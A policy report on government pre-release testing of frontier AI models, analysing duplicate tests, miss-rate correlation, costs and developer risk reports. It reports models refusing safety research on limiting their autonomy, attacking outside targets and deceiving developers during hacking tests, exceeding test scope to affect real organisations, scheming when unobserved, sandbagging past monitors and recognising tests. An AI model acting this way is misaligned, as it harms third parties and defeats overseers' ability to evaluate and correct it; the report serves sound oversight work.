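By late 2025, the UK institute was also testing whether Anthropic's models would act against the people running them. That November, it spent eight days testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Its main concern was that a model working inside an AI company might sabotage AI safety research. It had also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment.

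The institute found no sabotage by either model, but both often refused to take part in safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, including research on limiting models' autonomy. These refusals could slow the research down.

The institute also measured how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test, since a model that recognises a test might behave well only for that reason. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 12.7% of runs without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute asked the models directly, Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling tests from real use. It may have noticed tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did and mentioned them less. The institute said this problem made its results harder to interpret.

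This work still overlapped with that of Anthropic, which ran its own tests on the same early version and came to similar conclusions about sabotage and awareness of tests. Because both used the same version, the comparison was more direct than it had been for o1. However, the two sets of tests were not fully independent, because the institute had built its test software on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. The institute made the sabotage scenarios more realistic than those in the basic tool.

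Government pre-deployment tests are not part of every release. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has no separate section on testing by the UK institute. In September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Claude Mythos 5. The article does not establish why Anthropic treated the two models differently. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after an incident, but that may not explain the decision.

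In its system card for the same release, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. METR tested the release, but the findings Anthropic cites from METR concern automated AI research. An outside alignment test would have been especially useful because Anthropic had just become less confident about the model's alignment.

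### Should governments test only what they alone can?

Governments could avoid duplication by leaving ordinary capability tests to developers and concentrating on work that needs secret knowledge. Nuclear testing at Anthropic already follows this pattern. The argument for extending it to other areas is that a developer can run a public biology test as well as a government can, while a government may be able to reduce Anthropic's uncertainty about state weapons programmes.

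The main objection is that secret knowledge is of little use without ordinary tests. If the institutes had given the early version of o1 only a classified hacking test, its trouble with calling tools would have lowered its score, and officials might have concluded that it lacked dangerous abilities. The institutes found and partly fixed these faults using practice tasks that contained no secrets. The security agencies, too, had attempts to review only because the US institute had first run an ordinary public test.

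Governments could ask developers for their scores on ordinary tests instead of running those tests themselves. The scores would help governments judge what a model can do, but not whether their own scaffolds work. A model may score well with the developer's scaffold and fail with the government's because of a formatting error. To detect such an error, the government has to run at least some tasks with known results on its own scaffold.

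This argument justifies less repetition than the institutes carried out in 2024. A few dozen well-understood tasks might be enough to check a scaffold, whereas the US institute used more than a thousand LAB-Bench questions on each model. In nuclear testing, OpenAI's unclassified questions could provide a similar check. If a model did well on them but failed a classified test that seemed no harder, officials would have reason to look for a fault before trusting the result.

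The proposal also underrates governments' technical skill by assuming that they are useful mainly because of their secrets. Anthropic values their knowledge of national security when they combine it with skill in machine learning. OpenAI credits CAISI's discovery of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent to a team that understood both conventional computer security and AI agents, and mentions no classified information. A private security company could have assembled a similar team. If CAISI had run only the tests that a government alone could run, it would probably not have looked for those flaws.

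## How much a second test lowers the chance of missing a danger

CAISI found previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but more often a second team tests a model and finds nothing new. Either the first team missed nothing, or both teams missed the same danger. How reassuring the result is depends on how often each test misses a danger and how often both miss it. A test misses a danger when it fails to reveal a dangerous ability or tendency that the model has.

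### Three meanings of "verification"

People use the word "verification" for three different activities:

1. **Repeating a test.** A second team runs the same tasks on the same version of the model in the same way. This can catch bad luck and mistakes in running or scoring the test, but it will reproduce any flaw in the test's design.
2. **Asking the same question by another method.** A second team uses its own tasks or its own scaffold. This can reveal a danger that the first method would never have shown, but when the results differ, it is often unclear why.
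3. **Checking the developer's report.** An outsider examines the developer's records to see whether it ran the tests it described and got the results it published. This can expose dishonesty, but an honest account of a poor test will pass.

The 2024 joint tests mostly covered the same questions as the developers' own tests but used different methods. None strictly repeated a developer's test, even on ProtocolQA. The US institute did rerun LAB-Bench under the original conditions, but this repeated the work of FutureHouse, which made the benchmark, rather than that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

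The institutes also did not check whether the developers were honest. The joint o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI does not describe any review of OpenAI's records or scores, and OpenAI left the institutes' results out of its system card.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for more outside audits, which it defines as rigorous evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, together with verification of the developer's safety and security claims. Both parts require secure access to the developer's unpublished information. In 2024, the institutes had access to the models, but neither joint report mentions access to the developers' test logs.

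Developers have not committed to having outsiders repeat their evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 50% on this point because Anthropic promised to publish key materials from its evaluations but did not require a third party to replicate the results.

Some outsiders have started to examine the reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, but does not test the models. This is a step towards checking a developer's honesty. However, a reviewer who has only the published card can find gaps and contradictions in it but cannot see figures the developer left out.

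Governments still usually test with a different method from the developer's. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five hacking benchmarks that it chose, alongside the UK institute's tests on simulated networks.

### The chance that both tests miss

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. The developer's test misses it with probability *m*₁ and the institute's test misses it with probability *m*₂. If *r* is the correlation between the misses, then:

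P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the chance that both tests miss the danger if their misses are independent. The second term adjusts for misses that tend to happen together.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each test gets a 1 if it misses the danger and a 0 if it doesn't. The average of the product of these two numbers is the chance that both tests miss, so their covariance is that chance minus *m*₁*m*₂. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and each standard deviation is √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is that test's chance of missing. Solving for the chance that both miss gives the formula.

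If each test misses 20% of the time, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16:

| Correlation | Both tests miss | Share of the first test's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

These inputs, like the others below, are illustrative. Nobody has measured the miss rates of the 2024 tests or the correlation between them. To do so, testers would need models whose dangerous abilities they already knew. The formula is still useful for comparing different kinds of second test.

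A less accurate test can be a better second test if its misses are less correlated with the first test's. If the developer's test misses a danger 20% of the time and the institute's misses it 50% of the time, and the misses are independent, both tests miss it 10% of the time. That is slightly better than the 12% from two tests that each miss 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. An institute with little time may therefore contribute more with a rough test of its own than with a careful version of the developer's.

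The correlation can also be negative if testers deliberately cover each other's gaps. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a danger, a correlation of −0.25 would mean that they never both miss it. Testers could aim for this only if they told each other what they had left out.

When a test is repeated in nearly the same way, the correlation between the two tests' misses is probably close to 1. The US institute's two runs of Cybench on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet offer some evidence of this. Claude failed 27 of the 40 tasks in November. In December it had ten more attempts at each of those tasks, with a somewhat different agent, and solved at most two. Most of these failures were probably not misses, because the tasks were beyond the model. But if the model could have solved some of them with better elicitation, rerunning the test did little to show it.

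### The price in false alarms

A second test also creates a second chance of a false alarm. Suppose each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, and officials act if either test raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is 14.5%, and with a correlation of 1, it is 10%, the same as with one test. Highly correlated tests usually give the same answer, so the second test adds few false alarms and catches few extra dangers.

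The size of this trade-off depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. With the error rates above, a single test would miss two of them on average and wrongly flag nine harmless models. Adding an independent second test would reduce the misses to 0.4 and increase the false alarms to about 17. The second test is worth adding if a false alarm means a few more days of testing, but not if it means cancelling a release.

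Officials could instead act only when both tests raise an alarm. That would cut false alarms to 1%, but officials would fail to act on 36% of dangerous models, more than with one test alone. Investigating after a single alarm seems better than either rule. OpenAI did something like this when people read the transcripts of o1's attempts that an automatic grader had marked as successful.

### What the 2024 testers shared

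Several features of the 2024 tests could have made different testers miss the same thing.

| Shared feature | Testers affected | How it could hide an ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benchmarks | The US institute; OpenAI, for ProtocolQA | Everyone who uses a benchmark inherits its gaps and scoring mistakes |
| One basic agent design | Both institutes | A model that needs a different design looks weak to both |
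| Borrowed tasks | The UK institute, METR and OpenAI | A badly designed task misleads each tester who uses it |
| Short access | Both institutes | Staff run out of time to find better prompts and tools |
| A model version chosen by the developer | Both institutes | A fault in that version lowers every score |

The institutes also limited spending on each task. US AISI and UK AISI write that they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for much less than it would cost to have a person do the same work, so the results may understate what the model could achieve with a larger budget. They give the same warning for o1. The UK institute did not read every transcript from its software tasks, so an agent could have done the work properly but failed because of a formatting error.

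Public benchmarks can also cause false alarms, because contamination inflates scores. Two testers who use the same public tasks could then raise the same false alarm.

On most of the shared features, the two institutes are more like each other than either is like OpenAI. The second institute therefore probably added less to the first institute's results than either added to OpenAI's.

Other features made it less likely that the tests would miss the same danger. The UK institute's hacking tasks were private, so the developer could not have prepared for them or trained the model on them. Each institute had its own staff, who would not have made all the same mistakes. OpenAI and METR used other scaffolds. Neither institute stood to earn money from a release.

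The hacking results suggest these differences mattered. OpenAI and the US institute ranked o1 and o1-preview in opposite orders, and someone with only the UK institute's results would have missed o1's possible advance in cryptography.

### Developers' incentives and skill

OpenAI's own rules could have stopped it from releasing o1 if a test had revealed more danger. A developer in that position might under-elicit, by stopping work on a test once the result is acceptable, or under-report, by publishing only some of what it found. Under-eliciting doesn't require bad faith, because staff who expect a low score may not look very hard for a fault in the test that would explain it.

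*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that third-party evaluators are valuable partly for their diversity, the thousands of people willing to take part, and their lack of commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The government institutes are only partly independent in this last sense. They have no commercial stake, but they test models before release under agreements with the developers, who can withhold a model.

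eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Anthropic did not give the UK institute the model before release, so the institute could not check the improvement until then.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns about developers that publish results only for models with safeguards applied. Such a model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone jailbroke it. OpenAI avoided this problem in parts of its o1 report by including results for the research version.

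On some subjects, most of the published evidence comes from outside evaluators. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) examined 248 sources published after models' release and found that 211 contained only third-party evaluations, while 17 contained only developers' own. The study covers social impacts, not dangerous capabilities, and a developer that publishes little may have tested little or kept its results private.

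None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic held anything back in 2024. OpenAI reported METR's opinion that o1 could do better than METR's tests had shown. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra also included unflattering results from the UK institute.

The UK institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The model sometimes attacked targets outside the test. For example, it tried to get malicious code into open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. OpenAI reports that such attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

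OpenAI's own results were more favourable. The company simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, and its monitor flagged 34 responses for serious misbehaviour, less than half as many as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests checked whether the model stays within its limits, but repeating OpenAI's simulation would probably not have revealed the behaviour the UK institute found.

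The main reply to the concern about incentives is that developers are better at elicitation. They know how they trained the model to use tools, and they can retrain it to bring out a particular ability. METR had neither advantage when it tested o1, and most of the failures it saw were probably spurious. OpenAI still called its own results a lower bound, writing that more prompting or retraining, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers had seen.

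Both arguments are about how often a test misses a danger. A second test matters a great deal if weak incentives make the developer's test worse, but much less if the developer's skill makes its test much better than the institute's.

| Assumption | Developer misses | Institute misses | Both miss, correlation 0 | Both miss, correlation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer looks less hard | 40% | 20% | 8% | 14% |
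| The developer elicits better | 10% | 40% | 4% | 8% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the second test lowers the chance of a miss by 26 percentage points in the first case, but by only about 2 in the second. Both assumptions could be partly true, since a developer can have the best tools and still stop testing too early. Developers could lower the institutes' miss rate by sharing tool formats or retraining the model on request, without requiring anyone to trust the developer's own conclusion.

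A second test is a poor way to catch a developer under-reporting its model's dangerous capabilities. If the institutes had found far more ability in o1 than OpenAI did, differences in tasks, scaffolds and model versions could have explained the gap. To check OpenAI's honesty, an institute would have needed either the transcripts behind OpenAI's scores or the same model version and scaffold.

### Models that recognise tests

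So far, testers have missed dangers because of the methods they used. But a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could lead every tester to miss a danger, even if they shared no tasks, staff or software.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model hides its danger in every test. If it doesn't, each test independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. One test would then miss it 28% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), and two tests would both miss it 13.6% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2²). More tests of the same kind would never bring the figure below 10%.

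There was already some evidence of this kind of behaviour in 2024. OpenAI reports that in 37% of the scenarios Apollo Research used to test o1, the model pursued its developer's goals when it believed it was being evaluated, and its own when it believed it was in use with little oversight. Apollo designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use. The joint o1 report describes no check for whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

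Newer models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Two of the researchers work at the UK institute. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the older ones.

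The collection included tasks from Cybench, which the US institute had used in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 identified these as tests about 60% of the time when the researchers asked one question, and at least 95% of the time when they asked another. Because its answers depended heavily on the wording, a tester who asked only one question could easily underestimate the model's ability to recognize tests.

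These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They do not show whether the matter comes up in a model's reasoning unprompted or affects what the model does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment tests in which the UK institute tries to measure both the ability and the unprompted tendency.

This problem has caused both developers and outside testers to lose confidence in results. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model had often mentioned being in a test, so the scenarios might not show how it would behave in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

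Apollo had similar trouble with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because its testing lasted only three days. If OpenAI and Apollo both see good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, their agreement is only weak evidence that the model would behave well outside one.

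Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

A model's ability to recognize tests is most obviously a problem for alignment tests, which it can pass by behaving well during the test. To hide its abilities in a test of hacking or biology, a model would have to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists sandbagging among the abilities that the institute tests for. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it could do so without being detected by monitors built to catch it, though this doesn't show that it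 tends to underperform without being told to.

Some experiments suggest that recognition could also affect capability scores. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models strategically underperformed more often when adversarial prompts heightened their awareness of being evaluated. The paper recommends testing models in a range of set-ups instead of a single fixed one. The institutes' single agent design was also a weakness by this standard.

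It is still unclear how much a model's behaviour changes because it recognises a test. In some experiments, researchers alter a model's internal states to make it more or less aware of a test, and its behaviour changes. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the same alteration may directly affect the parts of the model that make it refuse requests, so its behaviour could change even if awareness had no effect.

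False alarms can also occur when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In the UK institute's hacking simulations, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute was running further experiments to find out whether that was the reason.

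The most promising remedies are to make tests harder for models to distinguish from real use, or to look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. OpenAI's simulation used real tasks from its staff, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in only 9.6% of them. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding those tasks could not remove cases where a model noticed the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Finding those cases requires access to the model's internal states, which outside testers generally lack for the leading closed models.

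## What repetition costs and what else the effort could buy

A second test can catch a danger that the first one missed. But the institutes have limited staff and only brief access to each model, so the value of repeating a test depends partly on what else they could have done in that time.

### Staff, money and the pace of releases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million per financial year and a technical staff of more than 100. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. AISI reported that by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models in about two years. If it had spent the full £66 million a year on testing, each model would have cost at most £4.4 million on average. The real figure must be much lower, because the institute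 also researches other subjects, such as how to oversee AI systems that may be misaligned.

The best public measure of the scale of the US institute's testing is NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026. The two counts are not comparable, since several evaluations could be of the same model.

Releases now come much faster than in 2024, when the two jointly tested models came out six weeks apart. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five models in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out early in the month, and Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22. The US institute published results on o1 in three domains, and the UK institute in two. Testing all five models the same way would have required 15 sets of tests from the US institute and ten from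 the UK institute in one month, not counting models from Google or Chinese developers.

Staff time is probably a tighter limit than computing. The UK institute needed five months to build the Zero Energy hacking range, while its 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in total. But in July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute that tests more models by spending less on each may therefore miss more of what those models can do.

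### What testers cannot do in a short access period

US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged in the o1 report that their short access limited their testing. They expected real users to discover techniques that would get more out of o1. They wrote that testers would need more time and resources, a wider range of agent designs, and a way to monitor the model in use after release to reach clearer conclusions. The UK institute ran out of time before it could find the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

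Access periods have stayed short, at least for capability and alignment tests:

| Tester | Model | Time with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | One week |
| UK institute | Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight days |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Three days |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days |
| UK institute | GPT-6.2 Astra | Four days |

More testing days would not make up for a lack of hard tasks. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to set that limit by testing alone. It relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. A tester in that position needs better tasks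 before the access period begins, and its staff have less time to write them if they spend the months between releases rerunning old tests.

Some repetition could also wait until the model is public. Axios reported that the US agreements allow assessments both before and after release. After release, anyone can run a public benchmark such as Cybench without using scarce early access. Those results come too late to affect the release, so waiting suits tests that are unlikely to change the decision. A late finding can still be useful when the flaw is easy to fix, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was.

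### Costs to the developer

Developers spend staff time on outside tests too, as OpenAI did in its weekly meetings with the UK institute in 2025. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. Each additional tester may need its own version of this help, and the people best able to explain how a model uses tools are often the ones preparing it for release.

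Delay hurts a developer more, but outside testing delays a release only if it continues after the developer is otherwise ready to launch. OpenAI was still running its own tests on o1 shortly before launch, so the institutes' work probably did not delay the release.

The American framework could make delay more likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it covers models that meet a classified threshold for hacking ability, and asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners". OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A full 30-day wait would take up 40% of an interval that long, although OpenAI could use the time for its own tests.

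Tests can also do harm. In 2026 the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic then had to investigate all nine.

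Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, and the institute has since changed this. The incident also supports the case for outside testing, because it revealed behaviour that mattered. But once testers know that a set-up can cause harm, running it again adds risk and may teach them little.

### A second test or a first one?

Suppose a developer has tested a model for biological dangers, nobody has tested it for persuasion, and an institute has time for one more test. If every test misses 20% of the dangers it looks for, and the misses are independent, a second biology test would catch a further 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of biological dangers, while a first persuasion test would catch 80% of persuasion dangers.

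Which test prevents more harm depends on the stakes. Let *H* be the expected harm in a domain, meaning the chance that the model has a danger there multiplied by the damage it would do if nobody caught it. Repeating the biology test is the better choice only if:

0.16 × *H*(biology) > 0.80 × *H*(persuasion)

The expected harm from biology would have to be more than five times as large. The table shows how this factor changes under other assumptions. In each case, a first test elsewhere would catch 80%.

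| Assumption about the domain already tested | Further dangers that one more test would catch | Harm factor needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One earlier test, independent misses | 16% | 5 |
| One earlier test, misses correlated at 0.5 | 8% | 10 |
| One earlier test that misses half of all dangers, independent misses | 40% | 2 |
| Two earlier tests, independent misses | 3.2% | 25 |

The second row uses the previous section's formula for correlated misses, which gives a 12% chance that both tests miss, so the second test catches 20% − 12% = 8%. The last row covers hacking and software tests of o1, where one institute's tests were a third set on top of those by OpenAI and the other institute. The two institutes' misses were probably correlated too, which would raise the factor above 25.

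Biology tests could plausibly clear a factor of five or even ten, because the worst outcome is a pandemic. That case is much harder to make for a third set of software tests on o1, which OpenAI had rated low risk for autonomy.

An institute often cannot choose a domain that nobody has tested. Anthropic reported no persuasion test among its dangerous capability tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI had tested o1 for persuasion in four ways, so a government persuasion test on o1 would also have been a second test. If the miss rates were the same in every domain, the institute should have picked the domain with the most expected harm, which again favours biology.

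The two tests may also take different amounts of work. If the stakes were equal, a repeat that took one week would prevent as much harm per week of work as a new test that took five. Reusing the developer's tasks is much quicker than writing new ones, but a test that reuses them is also likely to miss what the developer missed. With a correlation of 0.5, the repeat would have to be ten times quicker than the new test to prevent as much harm per week.

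The quality of the new test also matters. Staff who know biology may be poor at testing persuasion. If their first attempt caught only 40% of dangers, the factor in the first row would fall from 5 to 2.5.

### Spot checks and borrowed tests

An institute that mainly wants to check a developer's scores could rerun a random sample of the developer's tasks, using the same model version and scaffold, instead of running a full set of tests. Suppose the developer reports that a model failed every task in a large set, when it can solve 10% of them. A random sample of 22 tasks would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of including at least one that the model can solve.

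Spot checks would catch careless or dishonest scoring, which the 2024 joint tests could not do, and would take a small fraction of the time. They would not reveal a danger that the developer's tasks fail to measure. If the developer asked only about textbook biology, a sample of its questions would cover only that. Spot checks are therefore a good replacement for a strict repeat but a poor one for an independent test.

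Governments could instead lend their private tasks to developers, much as the Frontier Model Forum already shares SecureBio's virology test among companies. Developers know how they trained their models to use tools, and they can run the tasks on every checkpoint up to release. If OpenAI had run the UK institute's private hacking tasks on the final o1, the early version's trouble with tool calls would not have affected the result. The institute could also have spent more of its access period on expert probing.

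The drawback is that lent tasks are no longer private and could accidentally end up in a later model's training data. A developer could also still stop working on its scaffold once the score looked acceptable. Classified tasks would be even harder to lend.

An institute could look for leaks by lending half of its tasks, then running both halves itself on a later model. A higher score on the lent half would be a warning sign. The 32 private tasks that the UK institute had in 2024 would be too few for this. If the model solved about half of them, the standard error of the difference between two halves of 16 would be √(0.25/16 + 0.25/16), or 18 percentage points, so only a gap of at least about 35 points would be distinguishable from chance. With 200 tasks in each half, the standard error would be 5 points.

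### Reviewing the developer's evidence

Another option is to examine the developer's reasoning and records and run few new tests, or none. METR has done this several times with Anthropic's risk reports, which set out why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes its case on misalignment in eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports each claim.

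Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

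Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This took only a few people's reading time, and rerunning a capability test could not have shown it, because the monitoring is a system around the model rather than part of it.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

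The main difficulty with replacing tests with reviews is that reviews depend on test results. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion in May because someone had tested the model independently, and the October conclusion depended on how capable the models were, which someone also has to measure. If governments stopped testing and only read developers' reports, reviewers would have less outside evidence to compare with those reports.

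The evidence may also be too imprecise to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. This objection is strongest for misalignment, because a claim that a model scored 41% on a known set of coding problems is much easier to verify.

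Reviewers can learn more when they have more access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

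Relying on unpublished data can make a tester's conclusions harder to check. According to METR's companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of records they can't see, whereas they could check a score on a public benchmark by rerunning it.

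In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR does not deserve that trust. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence suggests that its reviews are still worth having. The institutes' testing also depends on voluntary access, so replacing METR with a government team would remove the social ties but still leave the tester without the authority to require access.

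The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different kind of independent assessor for the American framework. Under that framework, the head of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold and makes the final decision about which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch an error. The Federation would bring in research centres funded by the US government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, and already have secure facilities and technical staff. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable.

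Reviews and tests can also be combined with little extra effort. During its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its own results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A similar checklist in 2024 could have covered tool formats and known faults in the early version of o1, which might have saved the institutes some of the time they spent working around these issues.

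### Dividing the work between governments

Both institutes tested o1 on hacking and software. They could instead have taken one domain each and put twice as much effort into it. Suppose each institute's test misses 20% of dangers and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, so that 12% get past both. A single institute would do better only if the extra effort brought its miss rate below 12%. If the misses were independent, it would have to get below 4%. The two institutes used the same basic agent design and the same faulty version of o1, so a single institute probably wouldn't need to get as low as 4%.

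More governments are also opening AI security centres. Australia opened one in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If every new centre ran its own hacking tests on every model, each new set of tests would add less than the one before.

But dividing the work would remove useful disagreements. The US institute ranked o1 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at hacking, but Claude did better on the UK institute's easier tasks, so either ranking alone would have been misleading. Each government would also have to rely on the other for whole areas of national security, and events in 2026 showed how quickly that arrangement could fail.

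On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. Other outlets repeated the story, including Reuters, whose account appears in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The best confirmation came from a British official who spoke to Bloomberg, as Stan reports.

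Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. It had given access only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen it. US policy therefore seems a more likely reason for the decision than Anthropic's pause in outside hacking tests.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the UK institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The UK institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, four days before OpenAI published the system card, which fits that account.

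The case for letting the US test first is that if a model can find flaws in critical systems, defenders need time to fix them before more people can use the model. But testers at an allied government's institute add only a few people to those with access, and they may find dangers that American defenders would want to know about.

Testing in sequence also uses up time. The table shows what would happen if a developer allowed 14 days for government tests.

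| Arrangement | US institute's time | UK institute's time | Earliest release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both test at once | 14 days | 14 days | Day 14 |
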